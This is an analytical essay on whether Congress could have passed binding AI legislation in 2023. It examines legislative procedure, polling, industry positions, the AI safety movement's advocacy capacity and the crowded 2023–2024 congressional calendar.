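# Whether binding US federal AI legislation was politically achievable in 2023

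## How a federal law gets made, and what "binding" and "achievable" mean

Artificial intelligence became one of the busiest technology subjects in the US Congress in the year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Members introduced 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Inside Global Tech's *Spotlight Series on Global AI Policy* (2023) counted nearly three dozen congressional hearings on AI between January and October, and by then two bipartisan groups of senators had each announced a framework for comprehensive legislation. Congress gave some of its attention to the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Yet it passed no binding statute, meaning a law that imposes enforceable duties on AI developers. In June 2025, the Congressional Research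 Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still found only targeted provisions in federal law, none of which established broad powers to regulate AI.

People who followed the effort disagree about why. Some blame the AI safety movement, the loose network of researchers, nonprofits and funders who worry about catastrophic harm from AI. The essay *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* criticizes advocates of 2022 to 2024 for failing to insist on co-sponsors from both parties. Others think no tactics could have persuaded that Congress to act. A third view is that modest measures could have passed, but advocates sought more. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, judged the opening "too small for the ambitions thrown at it" and would have used it to build government institutions. Some informed observers were more optimistic at the time. In October 2023, *U.S. Artificial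 Intelligence Policy* (2023), from the law firm Covington, described some targeted AI legislation as likely to become law soon. Much of the disagreement depends on which law people have in mind, the date by which it would have to pass, and how likely passage must be to count as achievable.

### The path of a bill in 2023

A member of either chamber introduces a bill, which then goes to a committee. Each committee receives far more bills than it can work on, so its chair picks the few that get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win that vote. A hearing is a much weaker signal, because it commits nobody to a vote and a bill can advance without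 a hearing. The three dozen AI hearings of 2023 therefore show interest and little else. The majority party in each chamber chairs all its committees, so in 2023 Republicans chaired those in the House and Democrats those in the Senate.

Next the bill needs time on the floor. In the House, the Speaker and other majority leaders largely decide which bills come up and in what order. The Speaker was Kevin McCarthy until 3 October 2023 and Mike Johnson from 25 October. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2023) gives the party balance on 5 December 2023 as 221 Republicans to 213 Democrats, with one seat vacant. With those numbers, Republican leaders could lose three of their own members and still pass a bill that every Democrat opposed. A fourth defection would produce a tie, and a tied bill fails.

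The House has a faster procedure for bills with support in both parties, called suspension of the rules. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, but passage requires two-thirds of those voting. With 434 members voting, that is 290 votes, for example every Republican and 69 Democrats. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules* notes that in 2023 and 2024 the House used this procedure even for some spending bills, which it normally considers under terms set by the leadership's Rules Committee. The House could have used it for a bipartisan AI bill if the leadership had been willing to schedule the vote.

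The Senate majority leader, the Democrat Chuck Schumer, had less power over his own chamber. Under Senate rules, a simple majority cannot end debate on most bills. Instead, 16 senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If 60 senators agree, debate closes after at most 30 more hours, and the bill gets a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents can also force a cloture vote on whether to take up the bill at all, so a contested bill may need 60 votes twice and use up days of floor time. Democrats, with three independents who sat with them, held 51 seats, so even if all 51 stayed together, an AI bill needed nine Republicans to reach 60.

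Both chambers then have to pass identical text. They can trade amended versions or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, which each must approve without further changes. Divided control makes agreement harder, though by how much is hard to say. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman 2024) tracked senators' bills that got past the committee stage. In the Congress of 2019 to 2021, when the parties split the two chambers as they did in 2023, the Senate passed 46 percent of these bills, and somewhat under half of those became law on their own. In the next Congress, under one-party control, it passed 45 percent, and nearly two-thirds of those became law. House bills fared worse throughout. The Senate took no action on 61 percent of the bills the House passed under divided control, and on 56 percent in the Congresses just before and after. Three Congresses are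 too few to isolate the cause, and hardly any of these bills concerned AI.

The president acts last and can sign the bill or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and seldom succeeds. People or bodies that can stop a bill on their own are called veto players. President Joe Biden was probably the veto player least likely to block an AI bill, since his administration was imposing reporting requirements on AI developers by executive order.

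### Two shortcuts

The Senate handles much of its business without cloture. A senator asks for unanimous consent to pass a measure, and it passes without a recorded vote unless someone objects. Senators usually signal an objection before the request reaches the floor by placing a "hold", which is a letter or call to their party leader. The majority leader can disregard a hold but more often honors it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Holds" in the Senate* (2017), because the alternative is a long procedural fight and a search for 60 votes. Since 2011 the Senate has expected members to publish their holds within two session days. It is unclear whether that rule covers a phone call to the leader's office, so a bill can stall without any public record of who stalled it. Unanimous consent suits uncontroversial measures, but a bill that puts costs on large companies could draw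 an objection from any of the 100 senators.

The other shortcut is to attach a measure to a bill that Congress is going to pass anyway. The usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defense policy. *Defense Lawmaking* (Chuzi, 2020) observes that lawyers and journalists generally treat it as "must pass". Congress had enacted one for 64 consecutive fiscal years by the time of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and many policymakers regard it as a way to pass all sorts of other measures. This practice has become more common. By comparing the text of bills, Volden and Wiseman found that 36 Senate bills that had got past committee in the 2017–2019 Congress became law inside larger measures, compared with 102 in the 2021–2023 Congress.

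A provision attached to a larger bill needs no floor time or cloture vote of its own, but it does need the consent of the leaders who negotiate the final package, and they can drop it quietly. Volden and Wiseman note that the public sees little of this bargaining. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists the 34 laws from the session that ran from January 2023 to January 2024, and none of their titles mentions AI. But one of them is a 973-page defense act whose title would be the same with or without AI provisions.

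### Which measures are binding

Proposals in 2023 ran from studying AI to forbidding companies to build some of it without permission. They form a rough ladder.

| Measure | What the statute would do | Enforceable duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission or study | Pay experts to examine the problem and advise Congress | No |
| Testing institute | Give a government body legal authority to test models and write standards | No, where companies take part by choice |
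| Mandatory reporting | Require developers to tell the government about their models and safety tests | Yes, if a penalty backs the requirement |
| Liability | Make developers answerable in court for harm their systems cause | Yes, though courts enforce it after the harm |
| Licensing | Forbid developers to build or release certain models without a permit | Yes, before any harm |

The line between non-binding and binding measures falls between the testing institute and mandatory reporting, though real bills did not fit the ladder neatly. The bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar prepared would have created enforceable accountability and transparency duties for high-risk systems, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). The *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the same bill as a blend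 of self-certification and limited government enforcement. Both descriptions can be right, and such a bill would count as binding, though only lightly. The framework of Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was at the top of the ladder, with a new agency, licenses for powerful systems and wider liability. Other bills would have imposed duties on groups such as campaigns that run AI-generated advertisements or employers who monitor their staff. If passed, any of these would have been a binding AI law in ordinary speech, but it would not have regulated the developers of frontier models.

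An executive order can also look like binding law, but a later president can undo it. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers of certain AI systems to share safety test results with the government, as Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy* recounts. On paper, that made reporting mandatory. On 23 January 2025, the Trump administration directed agencies to revise or rescind the policies that had come out of the order, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body the Biden administration had set up without a statute, was exposed to the same change of president, as Leicht had pointed out a month earlier. Undoing a statute would have required a new bill, with its own markup, 60 Senate votes and presidential signature. The veto players who make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal, which is much of why advocates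 wanted one.

### What "in 2023" covers

On the strict reading, a law had to be signed by 31 December 2023, even if it took effect later. That gave advocates a little over a year after ChatGPT's release and only one annual defense authorization act that could carry AI provisions, signed on 22 December. On the looser reading, the question is whether the surge of attention to AI in 2023 could have led to a law by the end of the 118th Congress, which sat from 3 January 2023 to 3 January 2025. Bills introduced in 2023 remained pending until then and expired if not enacted. The second year adds drafting time, a lame-duck session after the November 2024 election, and another defense authorization act, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2025 NDAA*, 2025).

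The looser reading is a fairer test of the movement's claim, because hardly anyone who speaks of a lost opening means that it closed at the end of 2023. A law signed in 2023 would have met both deadlines, so if a binding statute was not achievable by January 2025, it was not achievable a year earlier either.

### What "achievable" means

A workable definition is that a law was achievable in 2023 if some strategy open to advocates at the time would have given it a realistic probability of passing. Advocates could choose which measure to promote, whom to court as sponsors and where to spend their money, but not who controlled the House. Constitutional possibility is too loose a test, because nothing in the Constitution prevented Congress from licensing AI developers, and by that standard every failed bill was a missed chance. Nor does the fact that no law passed prove that none could have.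 The definition has no exact threshold. A one-in-five chance would make the failure worth regretting and a one-in-five-hundred chance would not, but reasonable people will differ about the probabilities in between.

Needing several separate approvals lowers a bill's odds more than intuition suggests. As an illustration, if a bill faced five points where it could be blocked and had an independent 60 percent chance of getting past each, its chance of becoming law would be about 8 percent. With an 80 percent chance at each point, it would be about 33 percent. In practice, the chances are not independent. An agreement between the two parties' leaders would have improved a bill's prospects at nearly every point, and hostility from either party's leaders would have damaged them. So whether advocates could have helped bring about such an agreement matters more than how well they lobbied on any single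 vote.

The odds also depend on the measure. R Street's analysts supposed that more ambitious AI proposals were less likely to advance. If they were right, Congress was more likely to pass a reporting requirement than a licensing requirement. Even if a law was achievable, its failure doesn't prove that advocates wasted an opportunity, because a bill with a one-in-five chance fails four times in five even when its supporters do everything well. To show that they wasted one, a critic has to point to a different strategy, available then, with noticeably better odds than the one they followed.

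### The policy window

The term "window", used constantly in this dispute, comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book described federal policymaking as three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that specialists develop slowly, and politics, meaning the public mood and who holds power. A window opens when the three can be joined, usually for a short time. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that most windows close before anyone has used them. Because attention shifts faster than solutions can be drafted, advocates need a solution ready before the window opens. Those who miss it "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along", as Kingdon writes in a line quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*.

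Advocates made the same argument for haste: "We're having an AI moment. It will not last forever," wrote the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. But the metaphor is loose enough to fit almost any outcome. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge scholars' complaints that people who apply it define its terms inconsistently. They add that Kingdon's framework originally explained how subjects reach the agenda. AI plainly reached the agenda in 2023, but enactment was a further step. Those who think an opening was lost blame the second stream, because advocates had no finished bill with sponsors from both parties. Others think there was never an opening. They blame the third stream and doubt that better drafting would have found nine Republican senators or a willing Speaker.

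## The case that a law was within reach and was lost

Several people who watched Congress closely in 2023 later called that year a lost chance to pass an AI law, but they blame different people. "The U.S. Congress missed an opportunity," wrote Chakravorti (2024), in *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation*, after the Senate produced a road map on AI instead of a law. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified to the Senate in May 2023, faults politicians and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Others fault the safety movement. "We should have started massive lobbying efforts a few years ago," wrote Jason Green-Lowe in 2025. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has closed for lack of funds.

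Put together, their complaints make an argument with five premises:

1. The public wanted rules for AI.
2. Members of both parties were interested, and neither party had taken a side.
3. The leading companies were asking for regulation.
4. Such conditions are rare and soon fade.
5. Advocates put too little into winning a law while the conditions lasted.

The conclusion is that a law was achievable and the movement wasted its chance to get one. Chakravorti and Marcus blame Washington and do not assert the last premise, which comes from advocates criticizing their own side. Without that premise, 2023 might be a disappointment, but not an opportunity the movement wasted.

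### What the public wanted

In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Holly Elmore, who began campaigning for a pause in AI development that spring, remembers the polls as a turning point. People in AI safety had long assumed that ordinary voters would never understand the issue and that politicians would think anyone who raised it was crazy. Then polls came out showing what she calls "wild support" for regulation.

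Polls in 2023 found much more public support for regulating AI than opposition to it. In April, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults whether the government should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. It estimated that 70 percent of the public would say yes and 21 percent no. In July, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,001 voters. The survey found that 72 percent preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up, while 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent opposed one. That summer the Pew Research Center, which does not advocate for policies, asked 11,201 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and most of the rest felt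 both equally.

All three polls measured what people favored or felt once an interviewer had raised the subject. Only the Rethink Priorities survey also asked how much they worried about AI's effects from day to day, and about 72 percent said little or not at all, even though much the same public wanted something like an FDA for AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, reports that AI still barely appears in most polls about which issues matter most, although its standing is rising fast.

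The public wanted AI rules in the sense that most voters would have approved of a politician voting for them. However, a politician who let a bill die had little to fear. This kind of approval helps a bill that is already advancing, but it does much less to force a reluctant committee chair to schedule a markup.

### Interest in both parties

The high point of bipartisan feeling was a hearing on 16 May 2023, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. It began with a warning about what happens "when technology outpaces regulation" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Senators of both parties repeatedly brought up social media, which they felt Congress had failed to regulate in time. Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, said Congress now faced the same choice. Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press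 or the atom bomb. Lindsey Graham, another Republican, complained that federal law protected social media companies from lawsuits by grieving parents, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed that Congress should not repeat this with AI.

Some senators went beyond regret and supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them. Marcus (2025) recalls in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, an essay written for the hearing's second anniversary, that "nearly everybody gathered in the room seemed to get it". By the time of the essay, he writes, officials were playing down the risks of AI, Republicans as a whole had become far more resistant to regulation, and Congress was trying to stop the states from passing their own rules.

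What senators' staff said in private is better evidence than what senators said at televised hearings, because the senators were speaking to an audience. The fullest account comes from an advocate who writes as Orpheus and was then working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, reports that in May and June 2023 Orpheus emailed congressional staff who handled technology policy and ended up with about 50 to 70 meetings. Most were with legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff.

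Orpheus had expected ridicule and met very little. Few staffers had firm views, and some volunteered that they were already worried about something like Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is or how many companies build frontier AI. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Orpheus was describing a licensing system for frontier AI, and many staffers asked to see it written up as a short bill. There was no such draft, only a policy paper of more than 20 pages for a Commerce Department agency. Orpheus later concluded that it would have been better to arrive with bill text and a one-page summary.

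This openness may have been partly politeness. Orpheus cautioned that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never admit that a meeting had wasted their time. A reader with some experience of AI policy in Washington replied that many staffers get their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen, but agreed that Congress was unusually curious at the time.

The staff's later actions are harder to dismiss as politeness. Some sent Orpheus drafts their offices were working on or introduced it to colleagues, and a few arranged introductions to members of Congress, two in all. But these staff were a minority, and a more typical reaction was relief that somebody else was working on the problem. About 10 percent of the offices, perhaps five to seven if none met Orpheus twice, were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Orpheus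 counted about four staffers who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill.

The offices that answered the email were presumably also more interested than those that did not. The account still supports the claim that neither party had made up its mind, but it gives less support to the claim that either was close to acting.

### Companies that asked for regulation

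Altman's testimony is the most quoted evidence that the industry was willing to be regulated. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked what he would do, Altman proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", could take the license away, and would make sure that developers met safety standards, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Marcus believed him at the time. Licensing was the strictest kind of measure then under serious discussion, and Altman ran the company whose product had started the debate.

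The industry was divided, however. Montgomery told the same hearing that IBM disagreed with Altman and Marcus about a dedicated regulator. SecurityWeek reported that she wanted "precision regulation", her term for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. A bill based on IBM's approach might have applied to a bank that used AI to screen loan applicants but not to the developer of the underlying model.

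Altman's support for regulation did not last. According to Marcus, when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he was trying to block regulation at every opportunity. Marcus now suspects that Altman's earlier support was never sincere, and points out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was calling for rules in Washington.

Altman's endorsement of regulation was useful even if it was insincere, because a senator could cite it against the charge that regulation would cripple an American industry, and because a public promise is awkward to break. But he endorsed only the general idea. A bill would have had to define the scale at which licensing began, name the regulator and set the penalties, and a company could oppose any of these while still supporting regulation in general. Advocates with a finished text could have asked Altman in June 2023 to back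 it by name, and Congress would have learned far more from his answer than from his testimony.

### A mood that faded and returned

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024) that the AI safety movement "probably peaked in March 2023", with the open letter asking AI developers to pause their most advanced work for six months. Cowen thought the letter was a bad idea and did not regret the loss of a law, but his account of what followed agrees with the critics'. By May 2024 Schumer's working group on AI had issued its guidance, which emphasized federal money for research and keeping the US ahead of China. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

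It is therefore well documented that the mood of 2023 faded, but it later came back, so such moods may not be rare. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes administration officials reconsidering about a year after Vance's speech, when a new frontier model alarmed them. By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking Congress for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. Interest had also spread within Congress. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 sitting members who had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over it, up from a handful in early 2023.

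One explanation is that advances in AI create these opportunities to legislate. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an essay from November 2023, notes that the hearings, the executive order and the talk of "imminent legislation" came soon after striking advances in language models. It concludes that those advances prompted most of this activity, rather than any special push by effective altruists, the philanthropic movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. If so, Congress is likely to get more chances as long as the models keep improving.

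2023 was not the advocates' only opportunity, so if they squandered it, they lost less than the word "rare" implies. But they did lose about three years, which Green-Lowe considers precious. He expects AI companies to become so rich, and so necessary to the armed forces, that the government will find them increasingly hard to control.

### Too few advocates

The charge that the movement did too little rests mainly on a head count. In 2025 Green-Lowe went through the public websites of organizations working on AI governance in the US, and the LinkedIn profiles of their staff, and sorted people by job title. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers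 per advocate. Allowing for errors, he put the true ratio between three and four.

He thought this was backwards. He argued that AI policy research changes nothing until someone drafts a bill from it, someone else persuades legislators to take it up, and the legislators pass it. Because each step multiplies the value of the one before, he said, a large research staff with very few advocates mostly wastes its work. He compared it to running a taco stand with three accountants. By contrast, he counted 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI alone, though most of them would have had jobs even without an AI safety bill to fight.

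Green-Lowe based the estimate on snap judgments about who belonged, and he did not publish the list. He was also arguing for a larger share of the funding that his own group had failed to get. He left out that group's ten employees; counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. The more serious problem is that the figures are for 2025, while the charge is about 2023.

Testimony from the time fills some of that gap and supports the same conclusion. Before going to Washington, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. The vast majority of those Orpheus asked had never spoken to congressional staff. Several encouraged the trip, but one fairly prominent figure told Orpheus not to go. Orpheus came away believing that people overestimated how much was going on behind the scenes: "I don't think anyone has the ball." Elmore had a similar experience. She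 assumed that her colleagues would see the polls and turn to public campaigning, but they were less enthusiastic than she was, and she began organizing it herself. Her first protest, outside a Meta office in San Francisco, drew 25 people.

The movement had access to Congress that few causes have, though. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, was paying for staff in congressional offices at the forefront of AI policy, including all three Senate offices that Schumer had enlisted to look into the technology. Critics told the reporter that this network, built with hundreds of millions of dollars, was skewing how policymakers discussed AI.

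The movement had paid for expertise inside Congress and for research outside it, but had spent little on lobbying. A policy fellow in a senator's office can explain the risks of AI and improve a draft that the senator already wants, but the fellow works for the senator and cannot spend the week collecting Republican co-sponsors for an outside group's bill. One reason the movement spent so little on lobbying is that until 2023 it hardly knew what to ask for. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2021 that there was no agreement even on whether hastening AI was good or bad, and he did not set out a list of policies he tentatively favored until 2023.

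### From interest to votes

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It also requires that a better-prepared movement could have turned interest and approval into votes, and the evidence for that from 2023 is thin. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of Altman's testimony that there was no immediate sign of Congress writing sweeping AI rules. An opinion piece in The Hill later described a "remarkable number of bipartisan AI bills" and expressed disappointment at the reluctance to move any of them forward.

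A bill needed nine Republican senators, and advocates could point to only two, Graham, who had spoken in favor of an agency, and Hawley, who had joined Blumenthal's framework. The other seven would have had to come from colleagues who had promised nothing, and the bill would then have faced a Republican House. Most congressional offices had also spent little time thinking about AI. Green-Lowe guessed that the average staffer could spend 20 to 30 minutes a year on it.

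The critics themselves did not expect legislation to pass easily. Orpheus, who wanted the movement to do far more, came home impressed by how hard it is to get Congress to do anything, especially when each party holds one chamber. Green-Lowe's group pressed Congress to pass its licensing bill at once, but he has said he was "not especially optimistic" about the odds. The group's main strategy was to have the text ready for a crisis.

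His own timetable is a further problem for this argument. He estimated that even a bill with passionate support in both parties takes Congress at least six to nine months, and that new advocacy groups might first need three years to build an effective mass movement. Three years from the release of ChatGPT is November 2025, ten months after the 118th Congress ended. By those estimates, advocates who wanted a mass movement behind them in 2023 had to begin around 2020, when almost nobody outside the field was worried about AI. The failure would then have been a lack of foresight, which the people who had to answer Congress's questions in the spring of 2023 could not have fixed.

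Green-Lowe replies that a campaign can be worth running even if it is unlikely to succeed, which is the best defense of the charge. Nobody thinks extra money and staff lower a bill's chances, and luck matters a great deal. In the summer of 2001 Congress was seriously considering a patients' bill of rights, which disappeared from the agenda after the attacks of 11 September. Tax cuts backed by equally professional lobbies had passed a few months earlier. He also believes the strength of the coalition and the news of the month matter more than the quality of the text, so a mediocre bill with strong backers is "pretty likely to pass" when its subject dominates the news. A smaller bill than his would not have needed a mass movement. A few well-placed sponsors might have been enough, and Orpheus had met staff who could help find them.

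This shows that more effort would probably have raised the odds. It doesn't show whether they would have risen from one in five hundred to one in a hundred, or from one in twenty to one in five, and only the second would count as squandering an achievable law. The evidence of the time supports reasonably well the claims that the public approved of rules, that both parties were curious, and that few people were promoting a bill. The companies' support was real but limited, and no bill had tested it. The claim that such moments are rare looks doubtful after 2026. Whether Congress would have turned any of this into votes has to be judged from its record on other technology laws and from what became of the AI bills its members did introduce.

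## The case that no strategy could have produced a law

In its strongest form, the argument that the 118th Congress could never have passed a binding AI statute is that the few leaders who decide which bills reach the floor had too little attention to spare. They spent much of 2023 and early 2024 on decisions they could not put off, such as choosing a Speaker, raising the debt limit and funding the government. Most of the other bills Congress passed had almost no opposition. A law imposing duties on AI developers was new, technical and certain to have opponents, so it would have waited behind everything else, however well its supporters had written it. A few dozen advocates could brief a senator's staff or draft a bill, but they could not control the floor schedule. This argument does not require members to have been hostile. It fits with the friendly, curious staffers whom Orpheus met in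 the spring of 2023, because their bosses did not control the schedule either.

### The calendar from January 2023 to November 2024

The House can do almost nothing until it elects a Speaker, and in January 2023 that took four days and 15 ballots, as Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) recounts. According to Roll Call's *Senate and House calendars now set for 2023* (2022), the Senate had planned a slow start, with Schumer leaving most of its business until 23 January. By then the government had reached its legal borrowing limit, and the Treasury was using accounting measures to keep paying its bills. February and March were fairly calm, but ChatGPT was only a few months old and Altman had not yet testified.

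In late April the House passed its own bill to suspend the debt limit (Congressional Research Service, 2023). On 1 May the Treasury warned Congress that it might be unable to meet all the government's obligations as early as 1 June, which the Congressional Research Service notes was well ahead of earlier forecasts. The hearing at which Altman proposed licensing was on 16 May, halfway between the warning and the possible default. House members had planned to spend the week of Memorial Day in their districts but were in Washington instead, and Biden signed a compromise on 3 June.

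Congress had its best stretch of the year in June and July. The House left for the summer on 28 July and returned on 12 September, under three weeks before government funding was due to run out, as the Washington Examiner's *House faces hefty to-do list in last week before August recess* (2023) had warned. On 30 September Biden signed a law that temporarily extended existing funding. Three days later the House removed McCarthy as Speaker, after a handful of Republicans turned against him over his deals with Democrats on debt and funding.

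The office of Speaker stayed vacant for 22 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Vacancies in the Office of Speaker of the House* lists seven earlier vacancies that arose while the House was in session, and none lasted longer than a day. Patrick McHenry presided, but the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2023) explained that the rules limited him to steps toward electing a Speaker, so the House stopped legislating. Members could have voted to widen his powers temporarily but did not. The Senate could still pass bills throughout.

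Mike Johnson became Speaker on 25 October with 23 days until the next funding deadline. Between 30 September 2023 and 23 March 2024, Biden signed six government funding laws, four of them stopgaps. Over the same winter, senators tried and failed to combine aid for Ukraine with tighter border security, as The Nation's *Town Called Malice* (2024) describes. The foreign-aid law did not reach Biden until 24 April, four days after a renewal of surveillance powers. A large aviation law followed in May. With the election approaching, Congress planned to spend only 35 more days in Washington that year after July, according to News From The States. A September stopgap funded the government past the election, and Biden signed the last pre-election law on 4 October.

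The official House calendar allows a rough estimate of how much time was left for anything new. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *House Calendars for December 1, 2023* (2023) records 169 legislative days up to that date, but many of these were pro forma sessions, brief meetings during recesses at which the House does no business. The House had 34 working weeks in 2023, excluding recess weeks and including the two weeks that leaders had planned for December. The table assigns each week to the month in which its Monday fell.

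| Month of 2023 | Working weeks | Lost to leadership fights or fiscal deadlines | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 1 (electing McCarthy) | 3 |
| February | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| March | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| April | 2 | 1 (debt limit) | 1 |
| May | 4 | 4 (debt limit) | 0 |
| June | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| July | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| August | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 3 | 3 (shutdown deadline) | 0 |
| October | 5 | 4 (McCarthy's removal and the vacancy) | 1 |
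| November | 3 | 2 (shutdown deadline) | 1 |
| December | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **34** | **15** | **19** |

Only ten of the 19 remaining weeks came after the debt-limit deal, and in those ten the House also had to handle the defense authorization and the annual spending bills. Roll Call (2023) reported a plan of 28 working weeks for 2024. If crises took up the same share of those weeks as in 2023, about 16 were left, which makes a total of about 26 between June 2023 and the end of 2024. Even that may be too high, since House Rules Committee Democrats (2025), a partisan source, counted 26 voting days that Republican leaders canceled during the 118th Congress.

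In another way the estimate is too harsh, because it assumes that a crisis fills a whole week. Committees can work on a bill while the Speaker negotiates over the debt limit, and a bill that passes under suspension of the rules takes up little floor time. Leaders who were already fighting their own members were reluctant to take on another argument, and that limited Congress more than any shortage of hours did.

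### How little became law

Press reports in December 2023 gave different totals for the laws enacted that year, mostly because Biden was still signing them. Axios' *Capitol Hill stunner* (2023) counted 20 bills signed and four more awaiting his signature. The National Archives lists 22 laws up to that point, but two of them began as joint resolutions rather than bills, which probably accounts for the difference. Biden signed five more on 19 December, bringing the total to 27. Seven followed over the next week, bringing the session's total to 34.

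Few of the 34 laws dealt with anything contentious. Eight concerned veterans, and two of those only named clinics. Three filled seats on the Smithsonian Institution's board, and one authorized a coin for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. The closest to technology regulation was a one-page law on 5G spectrum licenses. The defense authorization act made up most of the year's 1,114 pages of legislation. Axios found that the vast majority of the laws had met little or no opposition, and that the other main group was must-pass bills on debt and spending.

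Congress enacted exceptionally few laws in 2023. In the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*, which goes back to 1993, the lowest earlier total for a first session is 73, from 2013. All Congresses start slowly, but the 118th was slower than usual. DeSilver, of the Pew Research Center, found that the Congresses from 1987 to 2021 had on average passed 13.4 percent of their laws by their first August recess. When the House left for its recess in July 2023, Biden had signed 12 of the 118th's eventual 274 laws, or about 4 percent.

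The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws, the fewest since the Civil War, according to Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* gave a figure of just under 150, but this was soon out of date because Biden signed 116 of the 274 laws on or after 23 December 2024. The previous postwar low was 283, in 2011 and 2012, only nine more.

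### What research on gridlock adds

Political scientists were measuring legislative deadlock long before 2023. In *Polarized We Govern?*, Binder (2014) took up a dispute between David Mayhew, who sees the American system as self-correcting, and critics who think the Republican Party has derailed it. Binder used unsigned editorials in *The New York Times* to identify the salient issues in each Congress from 1947 to 2012, counting an issue as salient if the paper had run at least four editorials on it. The share of those issues on which legislation ended in deadlock rose over half a century to 75 percent, according to Brookings, which published the paper.

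That makes failure the normal result for a prominent issue, even when its advocates make no mistakes. But Congress still acted on about one prominent issue in four, and a law with a one-in-four chance of passing would easily count as achievable. AI's chances were probably worse than average, because many prominent issues come with a deadline, an expiring law or years of earlier bills, and frontier AI had none of these. Binder's figures can't be used to estimate how much worse its chances were.

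Divided control explains part of the poor record. Axios counted between 70 and 73 laws passed in the first year of each Congress that began in 1995, 2011 and 2013, when Republicans held one or both chambers under a Democratic president. If about 70 laws is normal under divided control, something else cut the 2023 total to half that, and the obvious candidate is the fighting among House Republicans.

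One-party control has not made Congress much more productive since. In 2025, when Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the 119th Congress enacted 72 laws in its first session. By 23 November 2026 it had enacted 149, according to the National Archives' *Public Laws*, compared with 107 for the 118th by the same date in its second year. An AI bill in 2023 would therefore have been unlikely to pass under almost any result of the 2022 election. This supports the claim that Congress was the main obstacle, but it also makes bad timing a less likely explanation.

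### Cowen's version: Congress preferred to stay ahead of China

A crowded calendar matters only if leaders would have used a free week to regulate AI. Tyler Cowen's May 2024 column, which the Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024) reprints at length, gives a reason to think they would not. Cowen opens by predicting that people will remember that month as the one in which the AI safety movement died. His main evidence was the guidance from Schumer's working group, from which he inferred that lawmakers "would rather face the risks of US-based AI systems" than face Chinese systems with no American rival to balance them. He thought the Chinese government's secrecy and recklessness early in the Covid pandemic had reinforced this view.

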